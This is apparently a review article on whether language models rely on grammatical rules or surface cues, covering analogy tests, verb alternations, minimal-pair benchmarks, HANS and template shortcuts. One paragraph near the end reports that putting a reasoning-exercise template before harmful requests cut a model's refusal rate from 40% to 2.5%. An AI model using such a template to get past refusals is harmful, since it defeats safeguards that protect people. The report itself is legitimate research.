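# Whether language models learn structural rules or surface cues: the evidence from analogy and alternation tests

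## What counts as a structural rule, a surface cue and an analogy

Linguistic generalisation is the use of language beyond the examples one has learned from. An English speaker can put a new verb in the past tense, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do much the same. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what the models have learned. A model may have acquired rules of grammar. It may also be following features of the word string that usually accompany the right answer, or extending to a new item what it learned about the most similar old ones. Any of these can produce the same correct sentence, so researchers have built controlled tests to tell them apart. Many of these tests use either analogies or pairs of sentences in which the same verb arranges its participants differently.

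### Learning from text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", such a model gives a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". Developers pretrain the model by having it predict the next word repeatedly across a vast collection of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make the actual next word more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 405 billion parameters and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, each a word or part of a word. Users then give the model a prompt, a text that it continues. BERT, an older and much smaller model that many experiments on grammar still use, predicts missing words from the context on both sides. Researchers mostly use it to turn a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers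 that another program can use.

The text used to train language models doesn't label subjects and objects. A model learns whatever grammar it does because grammar helps it predict text, and the same training teaches it other things that help with prediction. For example, it can learn that roses, dahlias and peonies are kinds of flower from Jurafsky and Martin's sentence "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers". It can also learn to associate professors with men from many sentences that begin "The professor said that he".

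A learner generalises when it gives answers for items outside its training data. The data never determine those answers, because many hypotheses fit the same examples and differ only on unseen cases. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, point out that which hypothesis a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some generalisations to others. When that bias is hidden inside a neural network, they propose inferring it from the network's behaviour, as psychologists do with people.

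### Cues and rules

A surface cue is a feature of the word string, such as word overlap, order, position or frequency, that a learner can use to predict the right answer without knowing the rule. A structural rule is a generalisation over categories and relations, such as subject, object or agent, and it applies whatever words fill them. To test subject-verb agreement, Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use sentences like "The computer with the programs is broken" in *Blackbird Language Matrices*. The verb is singular because its subject is "the computer", however many nouns come between them. A learner that matches the verb to the nearest noun would write "are" here. Such cues survive training because they often give the right answer, as this one does in "The computer with the program is broken" and in every sentence where the subject is next to its verb.

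Gentner and Medina (1998), in *Similarity and the development of rules*, take a rule to be an abstract schema that contains variables. People need not recite the rule each time they use it, but it should seem easy to state, and Gentner and Medina admit that this is loose. They also cite a more testable criterion from earlier psychological work, that following a rule should not depend on how familiar or concrete the material is. Someone who has the agreement rule should manage "the blick with the gropes is broken" about as well as the sentence about computers.

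### Two kinds of analogy

Researchers use "analogy" in two senses, and the claim that a language model works by analogy means nearly opposite things in each.

Relational analogy matches two situations by the relations among their parts and not by the likeness of the parts themselves. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, gave the theory on which most later work builds. It describes a situation as a set of objects with attributes and relations. An attribute takes one argument, as in LARGE(x), and a relation takes at least two, as in COLLIDE(x, y). To understand "the hydrogen atom is like our solar system", a hearer pairs each object in the familiar domain (the base) with an object in the unfamiliar one (the target): sun with nucleus, planet with electron. The attributes then drop out. The sun is yellow, but nobody concludes that the nucleus is. Relations carry over under the same pairing:

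REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) → REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus)

Some relations are also left out of an analogy. The sun is hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner explains this by a systematicity principle, under which people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass is part of such a system, along with distance, attraction and revolution, but temperature is not.

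Her simplest example is arithmetic. The analogy 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because all that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first.

This comparison is already close to a rule, because replacing the sun and the planet with "the more massive object" and "the less massive object" turns it into a general statement about central force systems. Gentner places analogies and general laws on a continuum. Gentner and Medina turn this idea into a theory of learning, in which repeated comparison removes the particulars until the learner has a schema of variables that can be applied as a rule.

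Exemplar analogy means treating a new item like the most similar stored examples, without stating a rule. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, offer it as the alternative to rules. They define it as inferring a new form x from a, b and c, where x is to c as b is to a, and c is similar to a. Gentner's theory does not require c to be similar to a. For example, the invented adjective "friquish" gets the noun "friquishness" because it resembles "selfish", which has the noun "selfishness". A rule that adds -ness to adjectives ending in -ish gives the same noun, so the dispute over word formation depends on less regular endings.

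Papers use "analogy" in different senses, and their titles don't make clear which one is meant. Jiang and Merlo (2025), in *Analogical Structure, Minimal Contextual Cues and Contrastive Distractors*, use it for relational analogy, in which a man is to the dice he rolls as an explorer is to a mat. Hofmann and colleagues use it for resemblance to stored words.

People, too, rely partly on surface likeness when they draw analogies. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to argue a point by analogy and could draw on popular films they had seen. When the scenario resembled a film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it shared the film's underlying structure but little of its surface. In ordinary life the two kinds of likeness tend to occur together, so going by appearances often finds a useful relational match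 as well. This correlation makes it hard for a tester to tell which kind of likeness led to an answer.

### Verbs that share frames and differ in roles

Verbs offer a good place to pull the two apart. A semantic role is the part a participant plays in an event: the agent acts, and the theme moves or changes. Merlo and Stevenson, in *Automatic Verb Classification Based on Statistical Distributions of Argument Structure*, concede that neither notion has a formal definition, though both are clear enough to sort verbs with. A verb alternation is a regular correspondence between two sentence frames that the same verb allows. Roll and bake both allow a transitive frame, with an object, and an intransitive one without:

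| Sentences | Subject of the transitive | Object | Subject of the intransitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player rolled the ball / The ball rolled | agent | theme | theme |
| The chef baked a cake / The chef baked | agent | theme | agent |
| The jockey raced the horse / The horse raced | agent | agent | agent |

The first two rows have the same sequence of nouns and verbs, but the nouns' roles pattern differently. In the first row, the ball moves from object to subject and keeps its role. In the second, the chef remains the subject and the cake is dropped. Merlo and Stevenson include the race verbs as a third class, in which even the object can be an agent, since the horse does the running. All three classes permit the same frames, so only the pattern of roles separates them.

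Ordinary text does contain surface evidence of that pattern. With a verb like "melt", the same noun can appear as object or subject, as in "cooks melt butter" and "butter melts". Merlo and Stevenson gave a learning program five numerical indicators of this general sort, extracted from large corpora, and it assigned verbs to the three classes with 69.8% accuracy. Chance was 34%, and they estimated the ceiling for human experts at 86.5%. A model that prefers "the ball rolled" may therefore represent themes and agents, or it may have learned which nouns tend to occur with which verbs.

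### Making the hypotheses disagree

If two hypotheses agree on every familiar item, we can distinguish them only by testing a new item on which they disagree. Suppose a learner has practised turning transitive sentences into intransitive ones, such as "The player rolled the ball" into "The ball rolled". Its success fits at least three hypotheses. It may choose as the new subject whichever noun follows the verb, or whichever noun occurs more often with that verb in text. Or it may know which role the verb's class gives to the subject of an intransitive.

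| Given sentence | Noun after the verb | Noun more frequent with the verb | Role rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player rolled the ball | The ball rolled | The ball rolled | The ball rolled |
| The wave rolled the piano | The piano rolled | The wave rolled | The piano rolled |
| The chef baked a cake | The cake baked | The cake baked | The chef baked |

The piano sentence can reveal that a learner relies on frequency, because waves roll far more often than pianos do, but it can't reveal that a learner relies on position. The bake sentence can reveal either. Merlo and colleagues describe the two alternations as a minimal pair because, in their multiple-choice puzzles, the correct type of answer for one verb class is an error for the other.

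The example is slightly imperfect because "the cake baked for an hour" is also grammatical, so a test has to establish from its context which pattern counts. Jiang and Merlo note that many of their wrong options are grammatical sentences that break the pattern set up by the sentences before them. For example, "The explorer rolled into a pillow" is grammatical, but it is the wrong answer when the pattern requires "the mat" as the subject.

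Exemplar analogy is harder to separate from a rule, because a learner that goes by overall resemblance uses the relevant feature too, along with all the irrelevant ones. Dasgupta and colleagues designed a test for this with made-up categories. Green objects are "dax", purple objects are "fep", and shape is irrelevant. The test item is a green circle. In the condition they call partial exposure, the learner has seen a green diamond labelled dax, and a purple circle and a purple diamond both labelled fep. Since feps come in either shape, a learner looking for the simplest rule discards shape and answers "dax". For a learner that compares whole objects, the test item shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps, so the answer is a toss-up. A control condition, which they call zero shot, leaves out the purple circle, and then both learners should answer "dax". The measure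 of exemplar bias is the accuracy lost between the two conditions:

exemplar bias = accuracy (zero shot) − accuracy (partial exposure)

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the measure on simulated points in a plane, using learners whose way of generalising was already known. A linear classifier, which is rule-like by construction, lost no accuracy. A Gaussian process, which generalises by similarity to its training points, lost a lot, and a small neural network fell in between. A working measure should produce this ordering, which also suggests that learners can rely on rules or exemplars to different degrees.

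The counterpart for verbs is a nonce word, an invented word that a model cannot have met in training. Suppose a learner reads "The girl vaked the hoop" and then "The hoop vaked". Given "The boy vaked the tyre", a learner that follows the role rule produces "The tyre vaked", while one that copies the known verb most similar in spelling, "bake", produces "The boy vaked". A defender of exemplars can fairly reply that the hoop sentences are themselves stored examples, and closer ones than any sentence with "bake". An exemplar hypothesis therefore needs a stated measure of similarity before any result can count against it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general complaint, which Gentner and Medina take up, that any two things are similar in some respect. So each test can rule out only the rival hypotheses its designer specified.

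### Contamination

All of this assumes that the test items are new to the model. Training-data contamination occurs when the training text contains the test items, or close copies of them, so that the model can recall an answer it appears to work out. Jurafsky and Martin give an example, though they don't dwell on the problem. A model that completes "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" with Darwin's name may have learned from other questions how questions and answers go together, but its training text also contains that book and many pages about Darwin. Gentner's 2025 article treats this doubt as a key question about analogy in GPT models, which one study found to be substantially worse than people on problems outside the training data.

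One way to test a model on words it has not seen is to use nonce words, which are invented for the test. Hofmann and colleagues generated 50 invented adjectives for each of four endings and confirmed that neither the adjectives nor the nouns that could be formed from them occurred in the training data of GPT-J, the model they tested. They chose GPT-J partly because its training data are public, which is true of few large models. With most other models, testers can only make it unlikely that the test items appeared in training. They can do this with a counterfactual variant, which is a familiar task with a changed convention, such as an alphabet in a new order. Both methods still leave some familiar material in the test. For example, the invented adjective "friquish" has the common ending -ish.

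### The systems under comparison

Contamination affects some systems more than others, and the experiments on alternations compare three kinds of system. One kind combines a pretrained encoder with a small solver. In Jiang and Merlo's version, BERT, with about 110 million parameters, turns each sentence of a puzzle into a vector. The solver, a network of about half a million parameters, uses those vectors to compute a vector for the missing sentence and picks the candidate answer closest to it. Jiang and Merlo train the solver on between ten and a few thousand solved puzzles.

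To test a prompted standard model, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B, the tester gives it the puzzle as text and leaves its parameters unchanged. The prompt contains either no solved examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot). A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3, receives the same prompt, but its developers have trained it to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Reasoning models are distinguished by this training, since a tester can also ask a standard model to reason step by step. Jiang and Merlo ran their prompts with and without that request. Newer models now outperform all four.

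A high score means something different for each kind of system. The solver was trained on puzzles from the same templates as the test, so its success shows that BERT's vectors hold enough information to solve them, but not whether the solver found the grammatical pattern or some regularity in how the templates produce sentences. A prompted model has seen few or no such puzzles and must first work out what the puzzle requires, but it was trained on far more text, which may include textbook examples of the alternation being tested. Jiang and Merlo therefore call their experiment a comparison between learning regimes and decline to draw general conclusions about large language models from it.

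## Sentence pairs and training sets in which a rule and a cue disagree

A language model assigns a probability to every string of words, so researchers can test its grammar without giving it instructions. They write a minimal pair, which is a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in one controlled respect, and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. The pair gives evidence of a rule only when the obvious surface cues favour the ungrammatical sentence or neither sentence. Much of the dispute over these tests is about how often this is the case.

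### Scoring a minimal pair

For a next-word predictor such as GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. The product is tiny, so testers add logarithms instead:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + log P(word 3 | words 1–2) + …

The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher total. Its score is the percentage of pairs it passes, and guessing gives 50%.

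*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) includes the pair "The sisters who met Cheryl bake" and "The sisters who met Cheryl bakes". The first five words are the same in both, so only the verb can make a difference to the sentence's probability. If a model gives the correct verb, "bake", an invented probability of 0.0004 and "bakes" 0.0001, it passes. A model that used only the previous word would probably fail, because "Cheryl bakes" is much more common than "Cheryl bake".

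BERT and similar models don't predict words from left to right, so testers score a sentence by hiding each word in turn, having the model predict it from all the other words, and adding up the log probabilities it gives the correct words.

Length and rare words lower the probability a model assigns to a sentence, whether or not the sentence is grammatical. BLiMP therefore pairs sentences of equal length that differ in at most one vocabulary item. Its 67 sets of 1,000 pairs cover twelve areas of English grammar, and a program generated them from templates written by linguists. Some of the sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally odd.

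GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence in 81.5% of pairs, and individual people did so in 88.6%. On subject-verb agreement the two were nearly level, at 89.0% and 90.9%. But GPT-2's accuracy dropped by 22 points when a noun of the opposite number came between subject and verb, as "Cheryl" does above.

### What a simple baseline can pass

Warstadt and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words in a large corpus. The model has no representation of subjects or clauses, and it scored 61.2%. They concluded that a model probably can't solve BLiMP using local word statistics alone.

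Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) reported less reassuring results in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*. They compared BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on transcripts of speech to children, with two 5-gram models trained on the same transcripts, one on the words and one on their parts of speech. At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on about a third of BLiMP's sets and on 11 of the 23 sets in Zorro, a similar benchmark with a child's vocabulary.

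They then wrote simple rules by hand that use only the sequence of words. One set of sentence pairs in Zorro is meant to test a subtle restriction on forming questions, but a rule that picks the sentence whose third-last word is "the" gets every pair right. Such rules averaged 84.35% on BLiMP, higher than GPT-2's score.

Agreement shows the problem well. In four of BLiMP's six agreement sets the verb is right next to its subject, and in the other two the subject is always the first noun. A model could pass the harder sets by matching the verb to the first noun. It takes a further pair, the third one here, to catch that:

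| Pair (grammatical verb first) | Match the nearest noun | Match the first noun | Match the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sisters bake / bakes | passes | passes | passes |
| The sisters who met Cheryl bake / bakes | fails | passes | passes |
| According to the sisters, Cheryl bakes / bake | passes | fails | passes |

A decent reply to this objection is that the people who wrote the rules had seen the test and could choose a rule to suit each set, while GPT-2 had only ordinary text to learn from. The rules therefore show that a model could pass without structure, but not that any model does, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues say they aren't claiming that any does. The sets where a 5-gram model fails and a neural model succeeds are also still useful evidence. On the agreement sets with an intervening noun, the 5-gram model scores far below chance and the neural models score above it,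 so the neural models must have learned some long-distance pattern, even if it is only "match the first noun". I would therefore put little weight on a BLiMP average and much more on particular sets reported with a baseline.

Warstadt and colleagues warn against treating a good score on one area of grammar as evidence of human-like knowledge. Their example is questions with a gap, such as "Brett knew what many waiters find", where "what" stands for the missing object of "find". A rule connecting "what" to its gap would exclude both sentences that lack a gap they need and sentences that have a gap they shouldn't, but the models mostly detected only the first kind of error.

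Vázquez Martínez and colleagues propose a different check, using ratings that linguists have published for 519 sentence types. Each type has eight examples that share a structure but differ in their words. If a judgement rests on structure, it should hardly change across the eight. People's ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, and those of the least variable neural model by 0.451. A trigram model, which uses only the previous two words, came closer to the human figure (0.331) than any neural model did. This measure therefore needs a baseline too, before the neural models' greater variation can be taken as evidence that they rely on particular words.

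### Word overlap and entailment

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reused the premise's words. This overlap cue often gives the right answer, as when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but doesn't entail that hypothesis. Of the nearly 393,000 examples in MNLI, the usual training set for this task, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that support the cue and only 261 that go against it.

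Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 examples from 30 templates. In half of them the cue gives the right answer and in half the wrong one. It covers three versions of the cue, each a special case of the one before:

| What the cue takes as proof of entailment | Premise | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All the words occur in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
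| The words form an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| The words form a complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

After training on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, it scored 95% or more where the cue was right, but 16%, 4% and 16% on the three versions of the cue where it was wrong. If these sentences had merely been hard for BERT, it would have scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so something was leading it to the wrong answer. People recruited online also found HANS fairly hard, scoring 76%, but they did equally well whether the cue was right or wrong.

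BERT got 0% on items that test whether a sentence entails the same sentence with its subject and object swapped, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Yet the same version of BERT did well on agreement tests, which require a model to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had the information, but that training on MNLI did little to make it use that information for inference.

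When researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT scored 100% on all parts of HANS. It might just have memorised the templates, so they also withheld some kinds of sentence from training, with mixed results. BERT handled new adverbs like "probably" well (84%). But when the only passives in training were non-entailments, it misclassified every passive that was an entailment, so it seems to have replaced one surface cue with another.

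*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary fine-tuning still has accuracies of just 10%, 1% and 5% where the cue misleads. The best correction that preserves its accuracy on true entailments raises these to 55%, 19% and 35%.

Prompted models vary widely on HANS. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on its items in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*. Where the cue misleads, GPT-4 without examples scored 100%, 73.5% and 80% on the three versions of the cue, while Llama 2 70B, given three solved examples from MNLI, scored less than 4% on each. Llama 2 70B scored almost 100% where the cue is right.

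A model that answered "entailment" to everything would produce the same pattern without using any cue. ChatGLM3-6B appears to have done this when given examples. It scored exactly 100% on the entailment items in HANS and 0% on the non-entailment items, and it scored 35.6% on ordinary three-way items, where always giving the same answer scores a third. Llama 2 scored 57.8% on the ordinary items, so it was doing more than repeating one answer.

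Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 2's accuracy on the misleading items to between 38% and 66%. It improved GPT-4's results on the complete-clause items but worsened them on the unbroken-stretch items. The written reasoning could also contain the error that the cue predicts. Gemini-Pro's analysis of "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" said that the professor made the recommendation and described the premise and hypothesis as syntactically identical.

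Model size still seems to matter. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a small recent model, scores 52.3% on HANS overall. BERT's overall score in *UNMASK* is almost the same, 52.4%, but it is the average of near-perfect scores on one half of HANS and near-zero scores on the other. An overall HANS score therefore gives very little information without the breakdown.

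### Cues in newer models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried something cruder on much newer models. They deleted every noun from inference items and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each system kept:

share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance)

On MNLI, RoBERTa, an encoder much like BERT, fell only from 88% accuracy to about 73%, although human readers find many such items hard or impossible to judge. It kept 72% of its advantage over guessing. On ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool strong models and so left fewer cues, it kept 24%. Seven large language models, answering without reasoning first, showed the same contrast between the two datasets.

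MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have recognised its items even with the nouns missing. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other language models write hypotheses for Wikipedia text that was only weeks old. Some of the hypotheses imitated MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known cues, such as putting "not" in contradictions. Without nouns, all eight large models in the study, including the reasoning model Grok 4.7, kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on those that avoided the cues (37–57%). When the researchers deleted everything except nouns and verbs, all seven models they tried kept more of their accuracy on the items that avoided the cues, which suggests that the cues are in small words like "not" and "never".

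I don't think the tests with deleted nouns show that current models rely on cues when the sentence is intact, because anyone judging a sentence without its nouns will guess from the words that remain. With nothing deleted, the eight models scored 93–98% on the cue-free items, so they can draw the inference when the known cues are absent. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take a similar view, that a benchmark can't distinguish two ways of solving it if both score equally well. Their new items have weaknesses, since a single volunteer checked most of them and the cue-free hypotheses are longer.

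World knowledge can also serve as a cue. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked models questions about sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". A model can guess who did the chasing without parsing the sentence, because dogs typically chase cats. "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" has the same structure, but world knowledge wrongly suggests that the waiter did the seating and the mailman delivered the mail. The test nests up to six clauses this way.

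DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, answered about 80% of questions correctly when sentences had one nested clause and 24–52% when they had six. Plausibility made little difference up to two clauses. With three or more, the models did better on plausible sentences, and at six the average gap was more than nine points. They seem to have followed the structure while it was easy and relied on plausibility as it got harder. However, they did worse on plausible sentences when asked what an action led to.

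The reasoning versions of these models were more accurate, but their written reasoning still sometimes followed the plausible reading instead of the literal one, or left out an implausible event. The implausible sentences also contain rare verbs, such as "echolocated" and "trumpeted at", which may explain some of the gap between plausible and implausible sentences.

### Training data that fit two rules

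All these tests measure what an already trained model has learned. Researchers can also build training data that a rule and a cue both fit perfectly, and then see which one the model learns.

The classic case is turning English statements into yes-or-no questions. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, trained networks from scratch on examples like the first two below and tested them on examples like the third:

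| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The dog can bark | Can the dog bark? | Can the dog bark? |
| The dog can chase the cat that is asleep | Can the dog chase the cat that is asleep? | Can the dog chase the cat that is asleep? |
| The dog that is hungry can bark | Is the dog that hungry can bark? | Can the dog that is hungry bark? |

A network could form a question by moving the first auxiliary, which requires only counting along the string, or by moving the main clause's auxiliary, which requires knowing which clause is the main one. Building the sentence's tree into the network was the only design choice that consistently favoured the structural rule, both on this task and on a similar one with verb tenses. McCoy and colleagues noted of an earlier question-formation study that even networks that agree perfectly on familiar sentences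 may differ on the new kind.

Those networks had been trained on no other language data. Mueller and colleagues (2022) found in *Coloring the Blank Slate* that pretraining on ordinary text makes a network favor the structural rule.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests whether models rely on structural rules or surface cues with a collection of ambiguous tasks, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). In one kind of task, a model learns to sort sentences into two groups. In the training examples, every sentence in the first group has a main verb ending in -ing and contains the word "the", and no sentence in the second group has either feature. The test sentences have one feature without the other, so the model's answers show which feature it was using. Control tasks, in which only one feature predicts the group, show whether the model can detect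 that feature.

Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words could detect the grammatical features after fairly little pretraining, but still relied more on the surface ones. Only the public version of RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, used the grammatical features with any regularity. This is consistent with BERT's results on HANS. A model can represent a structural feature long before it tends to rely on it, and a test of whether it represents the feature is a poor test of whether it relies on it, and vice versa.

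Models can also start to follow the structural rule late in a single training run. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty and colleagues (2023) found that small models began to apply the rule to the new sentences only long after their accuracy on familiar sentences had stopped improving. Models of intermediate depth did this better than very shallow or very deep ones. An experimenter who stopped training when accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off would have reported that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, learn the wrong rule.

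*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found that the training objective affects whether models learn the structural rule. Models trained to predict every word of the statement and question learned it consistently, while models trained only to produce the question from the statement often didn't. Pruning the successful models revealed smaller networks inside them, some following the structural rule and others following word order.

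Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I Am a Tree* that training on sentences with one clause nested in the middle of another pushed models towards the structural rule. With an intermediate mix of simple and complex sentences, runs that differed only in their random starting point could end up with different rules, and some wavered between the two during training. A single trained model is therefore weak evidence about what its architecture or data will produce.

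### Grammatical templates tied to subjects

The data used to train chatbots to follow instructions contain a similar ambiguity. If most questions about geography have the same sequence of parts of speech, a model can learn to rely on that sequence. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a sequence a template. The template of "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In the paper's opening example, a model that correctly answers "France" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same template.

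To study this in a controlled setting, the researchers trained OLMo 2 models of three sizes on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a book, had its own template. Every template said only that the two things were connected, so swapping one for another should not have changed the answer. But the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 94% with the template it had learned for that type of fact and 40% with one from another subject. With the right template, it still scored 93% after the researchers replaced key words with their opposites.

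Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning, but one of their own results complicates this. When they filled the right template with random words of the correct parts of speech, accuracy fell to 13%. The model evidently needed fluent wording as well as the template, and the versions with opposites kept much of the original wording. The surface cue it associated with the subject area may therefore have been a familiar phrase more than a bare grammatical pattern.

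The evidence from finished models is less secure. When judging the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o got 69% with synonym versions of its "in-domain" templates and 36% with the others. But Shaib and colleagues didn't know which templates the model had trained on, so they counted a template as in-domain for an item if the model answered that item correctly with it. A template that failed on an item is likely to fail again with a synonym in it, whatever the reason, so this way of counting produces part of the gap. They also call the GPT-4o results speculative, because nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the model trained on these data. They tested no reasoning models.

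Their security experiment doesn't have this problem. OLMo 2 7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when they put a template from a set of reasoning exercises in front of each request. The corresponding template from mathematics exercises raised refusals to 48%, so the effect depends on the template.

### Direct and indirect evidence

A learner with a rule for reflexive pronouns should need very little information about a new word. After hearing "Wug is painting herself", an English speaker knows that "Wug has devoted herself" is grammatical and "Wug has devoted himself" is not. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) measured how much information a small model needs. They inserted sentences with invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia, trained BabyBERTa models on the result, and scored them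 on minimal pairs. Each inserted sentence appeared in training between 0 and 100 times.

The inserted sentences gave three grades of evidence for the test pair "Wug has devoted herself / himself":

| Evidence | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|
| Direct | Wug has devoted herself |
| Indirect, with other words | Wug is painting herself |
| Indirect, with other words and another structure | Wug judges her work |

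Direct evidence, in which the model saw the same sentence it later had to prefer, generally worked, though sometimes only after dozens of exposures. This is weak support for a rule, since the model had already seen that sentence. Evidence with other words worked more slowly in about half of the seven grammatical phenomena and not at all in the rest, even after 100 exposures. This counts more directly against a structural rule, since only the words had changed. Evidence with another structure hardly ever helped.

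In one case, exposure to a new verb made the models worse at using it. The models read sentences like "Every lion hunts what no prey can wug", which show that "wug" takes an object, here "what". The test was to choose between "Some trees wugged the car", which is correct, and "Some trees wugged". With no exposure the models chose correctly about 90% of the time, and the more of these sentences they read, the worse they did. The most likely explanation is that they learned the verb's position, since it comes last both in the sentences they read and in the wrong answer.

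These models are tiny by current standards, and Oba and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would do the same. The form of the invented word also matters. In the main experiment, each word was a single arbitrary symbol with no internal parts. When the researchers instead used pronounceable words with an ordinary plural -s, the models passed 81–91% of pairs on three kinds of agreement before they were given any examples, because the -s already marked which nouns were plural.

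## Word analogies and the similarity shortcut

A word analogy problem gives three words, and the solver has to find a fourth, as in "man is to king as woman is to what?". A program can get many of the answers just by looking for a word similar to the third one, though in the 2010s many researchers took success on these problems as a sign that a program had learned relations between words. Similarity of meaning works as a cue the way word overlap does, although it isn't strictly a feature of the word string.

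### Solving an analogy by arithmetic

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) trained small networks on about six billion words of news. One of them, Skip-gram, learns a vector for each word by learning to predict the words around it. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors.

To solve a : a* :: b : ?, they subtract the vector of a from the vector of a*, and add the difference (the offset) to b. The result rarely coincides with a word, so they take the word x whose vector points in the most similar direction:

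x = argmax cos(x, a* − a + b), leaving out a, a* and b

Here cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|). It equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example. If man = (3, 1, 0), king = (3, 1, 1) and woman = (1, 3, 0), then

king − man + woman = (1, 3, 1)

| Word | Vector | Cosine with king − man + woman | Cosine with woman alone |
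|---|---|---|---|
| woman | (1, 3, 0) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| queen | (1, 2, 2) | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| girl | (2, 2, 0) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| king | (3, 1, 1) | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| man | (3, 1, 0) | 0.57 | 0.60 |

"Woman" is closest to the result, but the three given words are excluded, so the answer is "queen". A solver that ignored "man" and "king" and chose the nearest neighbour of "woman" would answer "girl", so the first pair affects the answer in this example.

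Mikolov and colleagues wrote what became known as the Google analogy set, which has 8,869 semantic questions, on relations such as country and capital, and 10,675 syntactic ones, on relations such as singular and plural. Their best Skip-gram vectors answered 66.1% of the semantic questions and 65.1% of the syntactic ones correctly. Guessing would score almost nothing, since the answer could be any word in a large vocabulary and even a synonym counted as wrong. When they trained several networks on the same smaller body of text, Skip-gram scored 55% on the semantic questions and 59% on the syntactic ones, compared with 9% and 36% for an older type of network.

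Some of the published errors are words closely related to the third word in the analogy, which already hints at the shortcut. Given copper and its symbol Cu, the method found Zn for zinc and Au for gold, but "plutonium" for uranium. Given Microsoft and its then chief executive, Ballmer, it found "Yahoo" for Google.

### Dropping part of the analogy

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested how far a solver could get without the offset. He used the same questions and three sets of vectors, and compared the full method with baselines that misuse or discard part of the problem:

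| Baseline | Answer is the word closest to | Treatment of the first pair |
|---|---|---|
| Only-b | b | Ignores both words |
| Ignore-a | a* + b | Ignores the first word |
| Add-opposite | b − (a* − a) | Applies the offset backwards |

On plurals, such as banana : bananas :: dollar : ?, the only-b baseline, which returns the nearest neighbour of "dollar", scored 70%. Even applying the offset backwards scored 45%. The plural of a noun is often the nearest neighbour of its singular, so a solver can find "dollars" without identifying the plural relation.

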